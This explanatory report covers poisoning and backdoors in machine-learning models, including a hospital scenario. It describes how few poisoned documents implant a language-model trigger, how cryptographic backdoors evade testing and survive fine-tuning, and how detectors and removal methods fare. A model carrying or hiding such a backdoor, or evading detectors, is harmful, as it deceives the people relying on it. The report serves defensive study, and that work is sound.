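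The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

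The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. In further tests, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share.

The fine-tuning results are especially relevant to the hospital. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly weakened the backdoor. If that pattern continues, a few hundred bad records from a vendor would still be effective among a million sound ones.

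The study doesn't show how dangerous such backdoors would be in practice. Gibberish is easy to measure but does little harm. A subtler behaviour, such as recommending a wrong dose for one clinic's patients, might take more documents to plant. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the hospital's model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during the original training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

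The study's result means that even small gaps in an integrity check matter. Its 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If a company checked all but 0.001% of a 260-billion-token dataset, the unchecked part would have room for about six times that many. Even a complete check would not help against an attacker who put 250 poisoned pages on the web before the company collected its data.

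### Would signed manifests have stopped *Poisoned Acoustics*?

Dahme, whose attack on a vehicle classifier appeared at the start, also proposes a defence. Each stage of the training process signs its output with ML-DSA before the next stage uses it, and a Merkle tree covers the finished dataset. Dahme concludes that only cryptographic defences of this kind are reliable.

Whether they would have stopped the attack depends on who changed the 48 labels. Dahme considers an attacker who can write to any unsigned file in the process, such as an outside intruder, a compromised labelling company or a malicious insider.

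If an intruder edited the label file after the labelling company delivered it, the Merkle tree alone wouldn't detect the change. Dahme builds the tree only after the software has converted the recordings into images for the network, so the root would include the false labels. The next stage could detect the change by checking the labelling company's signature on the original file.

The signed manifests would have stopped only the intruder. A dishonest labelling company would sign its false labels itself, and an insider with access to the signing key for their stage would sign the data they had altered. Every later check would pass in both cases.

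A much simpler check, measuring accuracy for each type of vehicle, would probably have exposed all three, because the poisoned model called nearly every truck a car. Overall accuracy hides this error, as Dahme shows, because trucks make up about 3% of the recordings, so a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most about three percentage points. Dahme's list of controls includes the check by vehicle type.

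There is also reason to be cautious about the attack's reported success. Cars make up 84.4% of the dataset, so a program that always answered "car" would score about 84%, and the unpoisoned network scored only 87.6%. If that network had recognised trucks well, failing to recognise nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered the score by more than two points, but the score didn't change. Either the unpoisoned network was already poor at recognising trucks, or chance differences between training runs offset the drop.

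Dahme also tried a backdoor, stamping a white square on the poisoned images as a trigger. The model misclassified 94.87% of trucks with or without the square, because so many truck labels were wrong that it learned the error without a trigger.

### Signatures in federated learning

In *federated learning*, several parties train one model without pooling their data. Suppose ten hospitals do this. A central server sends each of them the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and returns an *update*, the list of changes to the weights. The server averages the ten updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round. Every hospital can therefore influence the model directly through its update, without inserting bad records into anyone's dataset.

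Li, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Enhancing Quantum Security over Federated Learning via Post-Quantum Cryptography*, had the server and ten clients sign everything they sent each other. They compared Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+, the schemes that became ML-DSA, FN-DSA and SLH-DSA, on two image classifiers and a language model with 70 million parameters. Dilithium was always the fastest and SPHINCS+ the slowest. For the language model and the larger image classifier, the choice of scheme hardly affected the total time, because training took hundreds to thousands of seconds. All three led to the same final model quality, as expected, since a signature doesn't change the update.

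The experiment ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, so it didn't measure the time to send signatures over a network. But at four bytes per weight, even the largest SLH-DSA signature would add less than 0.02% to the size of an update to the language model.

Li and colleagues present the signatures as a defence against poisoning, but they assume that the server and all clients are honest, so the only attacker they consider is an outsider who alters updates in transit. They note that ordinary signatures already stop such outsiders. Post-quantum signatures would preserve this protection once someone can run Shor's algorithm, but they would not stop a hospital from poisoning the model, because it can sign a bad update with its own valid key. Li and colleagues also warn that an attacker who swaps the public keys when the parties first exchange them can impersonate anyone.

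Pokharel, Shaon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Quantum Learning over Near-term Devices*, apply post-quantum cryptography to models trained jointly on quantum computers. The small control boards of these machines have little spare computing power, so the system switches between three NIST security levels according to the threat it detects. This took about 49% less time than always using the high-security setting. The server could still select a malicious device, perhaps more often than others, because it chooses participants by a quality score that each device reports about itself.

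Signatures do help against someone who pretends to be many hospitals at once, if the server accepts only keys on an approved list. However, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the list reveals who took part in each round. The paper mentions *group signatures* as an alternative. They can show that an update comes from some approved member, and a special kind also reveals whether the same member has submitted twice.

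### How secure aggregation hides a poisoned update

An update can reveal something about the patients whose data produced it, so many systems use *secure aggregation*, which lets the server learn only the sum of all updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send the values 2, 3 and 4, and all numbers wrap around at 1,000. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret number: 310 for A and B, 45 for A and C, and 720 for B and C. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it.

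- A sends 2 + 310 + 45 = 357.
- B sends 3 − 310 + 720 = 413.
- C sends 4 − 45 − 720 = −761, which wraps to 239.

The three messages add up to 1,009, which wraps to 9. The secret numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct sum without having access to any of the individual values.

If C wants to push the model in a harmful direction, it can use 400 instead of 4. It then sends 635, which looks just as random as 239. The sum becomes 405 and the average becomes 135 instead of 3. The server may notice that something is wrong, but it can't tell which hospital is responsible. If C signed its message, the signature would still be valid.

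A malicious server could also send one hospital a model crafted to make the hospital's update reveal more about its patients. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (*ACORN*, 2023) recommend a simple integrity check against this, in which clients compare hashes of the model they received before they continue.

### Robust averaging and proofs of bounded size

Without secure aggregation, the server could use *robust averaging*, which limits how far a single extreme value can move the result. If five hospitals send 2, 3, 3, 4 and 400, the mean is 82.4 but the median is 3. Robust averaging can also suppress legitimate differences between hospitals. A children's hospital might send unusual updates because its patients are unusual, and those updates would have little effect on the median.

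Computing the median requires the individual values, which secure aggregation hides. The server can instead limit the size of each update and have each client prove that its update is within the limit. With a limit of 10 in the example, C can raise the average from 3 to at most 5, rather than to 135.

Early versions of such proofs required a lot of communication and computation. In *RoFL* (2021), each client commits to every number in its update separately. For an update with 262,000 numbers, a client sends 51 to 75 MB, 48 to 72 times the size of the update. The server spends about 20 seconds on each client.

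Bell and colleagues avoid most of this by testing many numbers together. Suppose an update consists of 2, −1 and 4. If a client gives each number a random plus or minus sign and adds them up, the total is at most 7 from zero. If the 4 were 400, the total would be at least 397 from zero. The client proves a few such totals without revealing the update, and these expose any very large number. Further steps make the limit exact. The proofs add only about a tenth to the data each client sends.

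The method still takes too much computation for large models. A laptop needs up to 80 seconds to prove an update of 250,000 numbers, and the time grows in proportion to the length of the update. At that rate, the hospital would need more than eight months to prove one update to all 70 billion weights, but less than an hour if it trained only a small add-on with 10 million weights. Checking a random sample of the numbers would be faster, but Bell and colleagues point out that an attacker can ruin a model by changing one or a few of them by a large amount.

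In the basic version of ACORN, a client that cheats on its proof makes the whole round fail. A second version identifies and excludes the cheater, but needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for 1,000 clients, according to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025). Their system needs three rounds of messages, with about 1.6 times the computation for each client. They set its parameters assuming that at most 5% of clients are malicious.

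Ma and colleagues note that in all these systems, a malicious client can still misreport anything within the permitted range. How much harm this does depends on the client's aim. Bell and colleagues cite studies in which size limits protected well against attempts to make a model worse overall and against some backdoors, but attacks on rare inputs still worked when the attacker repeated them round after round. The hospital has most reason to fear attacks on rare inputs, because a dangerous drug combination may come up only a few times a year, so few honest updates would correct the error.

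*SLVR* (2025) also tests how an update affects the model. Several computers, none of which sees the update, jointly compare each client's model with the previous shared model on data from other clients. This comparison should catch updates that make the model visibly worse, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur in the other clients' data.

### Which of these parts resist a quantum computer

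Many secure aggregation systems combine quantum-resistant parts with parts that aren't. ACORN can hide the updates with lattice-based encryption, which uses mathematics related to that behind ML-DSA. But *OLYMPIA* (2023) explains that the keys for this encryption come from public-key agreement between clients. If the clients use elliptic curves for the agreement, as most software still does, an attacker can record the messages now and uncover the individual updates later with Shor's algorithm, so patients' privacy is already at risk. Replacing the key agreement with a post-quantum method would solve this.

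ACORN's size proofs use Bulletproofs, a proof system that relies on discrete logarithms, so a client with a powerful enough quantum computer could "prove" that an enormous update is small. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, from September 2026, still uses Pedersen commitments, which have the same weakness. Nobody can exploit it before such a computer exists, so these proofs remain useful until then.

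Two other approaches look more promising. *OPA* (2024) outlines how a client could use lattice-based proofs to show that it encrypted its update correctly and kept it within the limit. In *PINE* (2023), Rothblum, Omri and colleagues have each client split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two servers, which check the update's size together. This adds only a few per cent to the data sent. The security of the splitting doesn't rely on any hard mathematical problem, but the two servers must not share what they receive.

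| Part | What it does | Quantum-resistant? |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA or SLH-DSA signatures on updates | Stop outsiders and impostors | Yes |
| Key agreement between clients | Supplies the secrets that hide each update | Not with elliptic curves; post-quantum replacements exist |
| Lattice-based encryption in ACORN and Armadillo | Hides each update | Yes, if the keys are safe |
| Median and similar averages | Limit the effect of extreme updates | Yes; they use no cryptography |
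| Size proofs in ACORN | Limit each hidden update | No |
| Lattice-based size proofs, as in OPA | Limit each hidden update | Should be, but only outlined |
| Size check by two servers, as in PINE | Limits each hidden update | Probably, if the connections to the servers are too |

### Tracing and removing the poison

Signed records are most useful against early poisoning once someone notices a model misbehaving. Suppose the hospital's assistant calls a dangerous drug combination safe, and a pharmacist finds 40 records in the training data with the same error. The hospital can compare the signed versions from each stage. If the labelling company's signed file has the correct labels and the vendor's later manifest has the wrong ones, someone changed them in between. If both are wrong, the labels were already wrong when the company signed them. The company can't easily deny having delivered them,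 unless by then anyone with a quantum computer could have forged its signature.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the links, captions and hashes in web datasets, similar to the logs for web certificates. The log would prevent a publisher from giving different users different lists and help people find and remove bad entries over time.

These records show where each item came from but not which items are harmful. If nobody can spot the harmful items by reading them, the hospital can look for their source by retraining. With 16 labellers, it could leave out the work of eight, see whether the error disappears, and keep halving the group of suspects. If one labeller is responsible, four rounds of fine-tuning are enough. But if two labellers each added enough poison to cause the error, leaving out only one of them would not remove it.

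Once the hospital knows the source, it can remove all of that labeller's records and fine-tune again from the maker's signed model. Recovery is harder for the maker of a large model. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training data, the first typically appears within the first half per cent of the run, so almost no saved copy of the model predates all of them. Training the finished model further on clean data takes less compute but is less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened their language-switching backdoor only slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

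In federated learning, the privacy protection makes it harder to trace poisoning to its source. The signatures show which hospitals took part in a round, but if the server saw only the sum of their updates, it has no record of what each one contributed. An update over the size limit would have failed the check at the time, but a hospital that sent a poisoned update within the limit can be identified later only if the hospitals kept their updates and agree to reveal them.

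## Whether tampering can be found by testing the model

Suppose a contractor trains the hospital's X-ray model and the hospital tests it before use. If tests could reliably find a backdoor, the hospital could accept a model from anyone, and signed records or proofs of how the contractor made it would matter much less.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors pass every feasible test if certain cryptographic problems are hard. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Its first result applies to testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and its second to testers who can also read every weight.

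### A trigger that is a valid signature

The contractor trains an ordinary model, generates a key pair for a signature scheme, and builds the calculation that verifies signatures into the network. The backdoored model then reads each X-ray as three parts:

- w, most of the image
- y, one bit that states the answer the attacker wants
- σ, the bits where a signature would be

The signature σ can go into the lowest bit of selected pixels, which changes their brightness by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. If σ is a valid signature on w and y, the model outputs y. Otherwise it gives the ordinary model's answer. An attacker with the private key can make the model classify any X-ray as healthy.

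Any image on which the backdoored model and the ordinary one disagree must contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an image would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an image, however many X-rays the tester tries. The backdoor reverses the construction of Garg and colleagues, which uses a signature inside the input to protect a classifier.

Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a triggering image either, but it may reveal that the network contains a signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for one lattice-based scheme fits into four network layers and looks more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that it would escape notice.

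Seeing triggered X-rays doesn't help anyone make new ones, just as published signatures don't help a forger. But if the hospital keeps its inputs and later suspects one, it can change a single bit of the signature and rerun the model. A different answer would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. It adjusts a weight only if a small change to that weight affects the output on the training images, and none of those images contains a valid signature. In most natural versions of the construction, fine-tuning therefore leaves the signature check unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to freeze a whole network by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and the usual training method leaves the weights unchanged. The hospital would notice if fine-tuning had no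 effect, but the attacker needs to freeze only the signature check.

### Which triggers a quantum computer could find

The model needs the public key to check signatures, so the key is somewhere in its weights. If the scheme uses an elliptic curve, a tester who finds the key could recover the private key with Shor's algorithm, sign a trigger and demonstrate the backdoor. A criminal could do the same to exploit a backdoor that someone else planted. A tester who can only submit X-rays never sees the public key, so a quantum computer would help little.

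If the trigger is an ML-DSA signature, even a tester with both the weights and a quantum computer can't produce one, under the same assumption that a forger can't sign a doctored model in the maker's name. The larger signature still fits in the image. At one bit per pixel, an Ed25519 signature occupies 512 of the X-ray's 50,176 pixels (1%), and an ML-DSA-44 signature occupies 19,360 (39%). An SLH-DSA-128s signature needs 62,848 bits, so the attacker would have to use two bits in some pixels.

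### A backdoor in the random starting weights

The second result applies to a simple type of network called *random Fourier features*. The trainer picks many random directions g and phases b, and for an input x the network calculates

cos(2π(g·x + b))

for each pair. Training adjusts only the final weights, which combine these cosines into a total. The sign of the total gives the answer.

To plant the backdoor, the contractor picks a secret s and draws directions g for which g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding s to any input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total therefore changes sign too, which changes the result from "needs attention" to "healthy".

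Suppose s = (1, 2), g = (0.3, 0.1) and b = 0, so that g·s = 0.5. For the input x = (0.5, 0.5), g·x is 0.2 and the cosine is 0.31. Adding s to the input gives (1.5, 2.5), for which g·x is 0.7 and the cosine is −0.31. Adding s also reverses the sign of the cosine for the directions (−0.7, 1.1) and (−0.1, −1.2), because their products with s are 1.5 and −2.5.

A tester could find s by trial and error in two dimensions, but with thousands, the tester has to decide whether the directions are ordinary random ones or almost satisfy a set of equations with an unknown s. This is a continuous version of the learning with errors problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way to detect the backdoor would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The proof holds even if the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random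 numbers the contractor used.

These lattice problems lack the additional structure that ML-DSA relies on. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm in November 2026 that attacks certain structured lattices, but found no new attack on unstructured ones. The assumption behind this backdoor is therefore, if anything, safer than the one behind ML-DSA.

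Anyone who sees an X-ray with and without the backdoor's trigger can subtract one from the other to get s, and then use s on every other X-ray. The signature trigger doesn't have this weakness.

### Random numbers that the trainer can't choose

Proofs of training can also miss this backdoor. The contractor tampers only with the random numbers, so it can run the algorithm the hospital specified on the right data and prove that it did. A proof that lets the contractor choose the random numbers would certify the backdoored model.

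The hospital can prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself. In practice it would send a short seed, which a cryptographic generator expands into as many numbers as training needs. The proof would cover the expansion too. The contractor should commit to the data and code first, so that it can't tailor them to the seed.

For a model with many users, no single customer can play this role, but several parties can produce a seed together. With two parties and numbers from 0 to 999, it works like this:

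1. The maker picks a number, say 412, and publishes a hash of it together with a long random string. The string prevents others from guessing the number.
2. An auditor publishes a number of its own, say 765.
3. The maker reveals its number and the string, and anyone can check them against the hash. The sum, 1,177, wraps to 177, which becomes the seed.

Neither party can control the result if the other picks at random. The maker could refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the sum, so the auditor has to treat a refusal as a failure. Committing with a hash also matters, because with a Pedersen commitment, a maker with a quantum computer could choose its number after seeing the auditor's.

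Other proposals differ in who chooses the seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) lets the trainer commit to a seed in advance in a way that others can verify. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) requires the trainer to use a given seed that nobody could have predicted, and compares this to Bitcoin, where the latest block determines the next puzzle.

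Software can undermine a sound seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that one function in the machine learning library PyTorch gave identical random numbers on five GPU models only for lists of up to 40,960 values. For longer lists, an honest trainer and an auditor with different GPUs could get different results from the same seed. Generating long lists in shorter pieces solved the problem. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) found insecure rules for assigning seeds in popular machine learning frameworks. It presents RNGGuard, a tool that enforces safer rules.

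Verifiable randomness works best when the hospital specifies the training method and buys only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when a customer also pays for the contractor's expertise, because there is then no agreed algorithm to check the training against. Verifiable randomness also can't be applied to an open model that its maker has already trained.

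### Detecting cruder backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that attackers use them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that their second result covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Pre-trained models like the hospital's assistant don't fit that description. A later method extends undetectable backdoors to arbitrary networks and language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, in theory, some backdoors can't be detected by any algorithm, whatever its computing power, so a quantum computer wouldn't help find them either.

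Many backdoors are much easier to find. When an attacker poisons a language model with examples that share a fixed phrase, the model may memorise some of them. One detection method extracts these memorised examples, looks for repeated phrases and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the method identified 36 of 41 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These backdoors produced a fixed output. In a harder test, where the backdoors made models write insecure code, the method found a working trigger in most of the six models.

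Those are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. The method may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger. A signature trigger is an extreme case because it differs for every input, so there is no repeated phrase to find.

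Other detectors monitor the model while it runs, so they can work without the trigger being known. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. They scored a backdoored case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the result may not hold for an attacker who trains the model to evade the detector.

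In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) detect backdoors using the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes. A backdoored model tends to be unusually confident of every word once it starts on its planted text, so their software raises an alarm when confidence stays too high for several words in a row. They report catching nearly 100% of attacks in most of their tests, with very few false alarms. The method should work well against a long planted message, but probably less well against a backdoor that changes only the dose in an otherwise normal answer.

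Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied backdoors that switched the output language of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the language normally. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. A detector could therefore monitor the parts that already control a sensitive behaviour, but a tester who looks for a separate backdoor mechanism may not find one.

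*ToxScreen* (2026) allows a larger comparison. It provides about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and scores a detector on whether it recovers the planted trigger. Some of the models also did unusually badly on tests of truthfulness or became easier to prompt into breaking their rules, which gives a tester further clues. But all these models contain backdoors that someone knew how to plant and label. High scores on them would justify rejecting a model that fails the test, but would be much weaker grounds for trusting one that passes.

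### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A hospital that can't rule out a backdoor could still try to remove one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Removing a backdoor from a language model usually means training the model further. *BackFlush* (2026) tested this on backdoors triggered by typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, which had worked 95% to 99% of the time. One version of the method reduced the success rate to 1–4% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Another reduced it to below 1% with almost no such loss. The tests covered only particular backdoors, so they don't guarantee that the method would remove one designed to survive it.

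For the X-ray model, the hospital could use randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Hiding an ML-DSA-44 signature in the lowest bits moves the X-ray by an ℓ₂ distance of at most √19,360 / 255 = 0.55. If the smoothed model's answer has a certified radius of 1.16, as in the earlier example, the trigger can't change it. But an attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes and encode the signature to survive it. A malicious contractor can also corrupt the model's answers for every image close to one patient's X-ray, so that the vote is wrong even without a trigger.

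Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this by never asking about the input in question or its close neighbours. They build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of questions wrong, and a user wants to know 23 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 23 + 40 = 63, then 58 − 40 = 18, and finally 63 + 18 = 81. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, even if the user doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

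The same idea works for a model that predicts a relationship close to a straight line. Suppose the right dose of a drug rises steadily with body weight, and a backdoor makes the model recommend 500 mg for one 50 kg patient. The hospital asks about patients of 60 and 80 kg and gets 130 and 170 mg. The line through these values gives 110 mg at 50 kg. When each patient has many measurements, the method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the real patient's measurements, estimates the dose from them, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. It needs no new training data, but small errors in the model can grow roughly in proportion to the number of measurements.

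The guarantee holds however the contractor built the model, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the hospital can check with a sample of cases. It also requires the true relationship to have a suitable form. The paper covers linear and polynomial relationships, and some that a short series of yes-or-no questions can describe. Nobody has shown that reading an X-ray or summarising a patient's notes has such a form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for everything, because when the right answers follow no pattern, cleaning a suspect model by querying it takes about as much data as training a new one.

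## How soon signatures on models must be replaced

Tests can't reliably show that a model is clean, so the hospital will go on relying on signatures. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today. How soon makers must replace them depends on when such a computer arrives and how long anyone will still trust the old signatures.

### Harvest now, forge later

In *AI Supply Chain Security*, Campbell argues for replacing signatures soon because models used in healthcare, transport or defence may stay in service for years. If a large quantum computer is built in that time, an attacker can forge the maker's signature on a counterfeit model. Campbell calls this *harvest now, forge later*, after *harvest now, decrypt later*, the practice of recording encrypted messages to read once a quantum computer exists. On this view, a signature must resist forgery for as long as anyone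 relies on the model.

That premise is weaker for a chat assistant than for a model built into a scanner, because the hospital will probably have replaced its 2026 assistant well before 2035. But a court may ask in 2035 why the assistant recommended a certain dose years earlier, and the hospital would have to show which model it was running at the time.

The parallel with encryption is also imperfect. A spy who has recorded an encrypted message can read it once the encryption is broken, and the sender can't take it back. A forged signature harms only someone who still accepts the old key. If the hospital stops trusting that key before anyone can break it, a forger gains nothing. Browser makers can act quickly. Mozilla says in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that it protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident at eMudhra, a certification authority,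 in November 2026.

It is hard to know when to act, because an intelligence agency with the first quantum computer able to forge signatures would have good reason to keep it secret. Everyone who trusts the vulnerable key also has to stop trusting it, and a hospital that entered the key in its own configuration has to remove it by hand. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Live Trading News, 2026) reports that NIST also considers new signatures urgent, because moving to them takes longer and requires more parties to coordinate.

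### The hospital's model in 2035

Suppose the maker signs the hospital's model in 2026 with an elliptic-curve key, and someone first breaks such keys in 2033. In 2035, a court asks the hospital to rerun the assistant on an old case. The hospital no longer has the model files, so it downloads them from an archive, where someone with an interest in the case has placed an altered copy.

An attacker who uses a quantum computer to recover a model maker's old private key can sign a doctored copy of the model, and a hospital that still accepts the old key will accept the copy. The date in the signature doesn't show when it was made, because the attacker can backdate it to 2026. Sigstore's short-lived keys don't prevent this by themselves. The maker deletes the private key after signing, but the public key stays in the certificate, and Shor's algorithm can compute the private key from it.

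If the hospital has stopped accepting the key, the doctored copy and a genuine one will both fail verification. The hospital then can't prove which model is real, and a maker that wants to avoid blame can claim that its own signature is a forgery. An easy precaution is for the hospital to record the model's SHA-256 digest in 2026, since no practical quantum attack would let anyone make a second file that matches it. The hospital could then tell which copy is genuine, though the court might ask whether the hospital had altered its own notes.

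A *trusted timestamp* is evidence from a third party that a signature existed by a certain date. In 2026, the maker sends a timestamping service a hash of the manifest and its signature. The service adds the date and signs the hash and date together. In 2035, the hospital accepts signatures made with the old key only on models with a timestamp from before a cut-off date, say 2030. The attacker can still sign with the old key, but an honest service will date the result 2035.

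The timestamping service's own signature has to be quantum-resistant, or an attacker could forge a timestamp from 2026 along with the model's signature. If the original timestamp is classical, a quantum-resistant service can add a second one later, provided nobody can forge the first one yet. The maker therefore doesn't have to sign its old models again, because a few kilobytes of new evidence for each model are enough.

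A log with quantum-resistant checkpoints and witnesses also proves that a signature existed by a certain time. A dishonest timestamping service could backdate a forgery, but witnesses would notice if a log operator inserted an entry among older ones. A log also helps if someone secretly breaks the maker's key in 2028, before the cut-off. A signature forged that year could get an honest timestamp without the maker knowing, but the maker could find it in a public log.

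| What the hospital relies on in 2035 | What the attacker gains | Can the hospital verify the genuine model? |
|---|---|---|
| The old signature alone, with the key still trusted | The doctored model passes | No; it can't tell the two copies apart |
| The old signature alone, with the key no longer trusted | Only doubt about which model is real | Only with a digest it noted earlier |
| A classical timestamp that nobody renewed | The doctored model passes with a forged timestamp | No |
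| A quantum-resistant timestamp from before the cut-off | Nothing, unless the service backdates or the attacker broke the key before the cut-off | Yes |
| An entry in a quantum-resistant log from before the cut-off | Nothing, unless the attacker broke the key before the cut-off and the maker missed the entry | Yes |

Timestamps and logs keep old signatures trustworthy, but they don't make an old key safe for new releases. If the maker were still signing with its elliptic-curve key in 2035, an attacker could sign a doctored update and get a genuine timestamp for it. The hospital would see nothing odd about the date, because an update should be recent. To prevent this, the maker has to switch to a quantum-resistant key, and the hospital has to reject anything new signed with the old one.

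### Why encryption has to change first

The hospital also sends patients' notes to its hosting company. If those notes must stay private for 30 years and an eavesdropper records them in 2026, a quantum computer in 2035 would expose them 21 years too early. Switching to new encryption in 2034 would protect only the notes sent after that. To protect all of them, the hospital would need to switch 30 years before the computer arrives. With signatures, everyone can finish switching just before it arrives and still be safe.

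Encryption is therefore further ahead than signatures. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* cites a Cloudflare figure that 73% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network uses post-quantum encryption. Mozilla reports that 52% of the connections Firefox opens use it, and that no publicly trusted certification authority offers post-quantum certificates yet.

It is unclear how much harvesting takes place. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. According to Live Trading News, Europol, the EU's police agency, found no clear evidence in October 2026 that anyone exploits this systematically on a large scale, but thought past thefts might already have supplied the data.

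### How large the quantum computer has to be

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break a key have fallen quickly. Craig Gidney of Google published an estimate for RSA in May 2025, and Madelyn Cain and her co-authors published one for the elliptic curve P-256 in March 2026. Google's quantum team studied a similar curve, the one Bitcoin uses, in the paper on cryptocurrencies described earlier. Three companies, IonQ, Iceberg Quantum and Alice & Bob, followed in the autumn. Most of the figures below come from Live Trading News, whose article also promotes its author's encryption software.

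| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Preprint |
| Cain and co-authors, March 2026 | P-256 | 26,000 neutral atoms | A few days | Preprint |
| Google, August 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Peer-reviewed, in *PRX Quantum* |
| IonQ, September 2026 | 256-bit curve | 19,397 trapped ions | 25.7 days per attempt | Company study |
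| Iceberg Quantum, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 72,000 | 3.7 days | Website post without a paper |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 "cat" qubits | 3.14 days | Company preprint |

The lowest estimates rest on the weakest evidence. Alice & Bob's cat qubits are designed to resist bit flips, errors that turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The company's estimate assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. The longest peer-reviewed time for a cat qubit under quantum control is 22 seconds, roughly 140 million times shorter. The company has unreviewed results of 44 minutes for a single qubit, and its largest error-correction chip has 12 qubits. IonQ says that no existing machine can run its attack.

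A slow quantum computer would be enough to attack model signatures, because a model maker may use the same key for years. Google's design works in minutes, which matters for stealing a cryptocurrency payment before the network confirms it. IonQ's small design would take 25.7 days, but an attacker could wait that long for a model maker's key. That design would be the greater worry for model makers if it worked as described.

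Today's machines are far from any of these designs. Quantinuum's Helios, which also uses trapped ions, has 98 qubits, about a two-hundredth of what IonQ's attack needs. IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120. Errors are also a problem. On Helios, an operation on two error-corrected qubits fails about 7 times in 100,000. Google's attack needs 90 million Toffoli gates. These are harder to perform, but even at the same error rate, more than 6,000 of them would fail. On a benchmark that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Helios scores 1,504, while factoring RSA-2048 would need an estimated score of about 250 million.

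The gap could close faster than those figures suggest. Cloudflare warns against taking comfort from the quantum factoring record being only 15. It says that, even by conservative estimates, quantum computers would break today's keys less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring. IonQ plans a machine with 10,000 physical qubits for 2027, and IBM and Quantinuum plan large error-corrected machines for 2029, though companies often miss such targets.

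AI is also making the attack easier to run. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed a circuit for adding points on an elliptic curve, one step of the attack, with one-seventeenth as many gates as the smallest earlier design but 12% more qubits.

In the latest survey by the Global Risk Institute, 26 experts put the chance of a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in a day at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15. These figures are opinions, but they are high enough that a model's maker shouldn't expect a classical signature from 2026 to be safe in 2036. Elliptic-curve signatures will probably be broken first, since estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break them are generally lower.

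### The warnings of 2 December 2026

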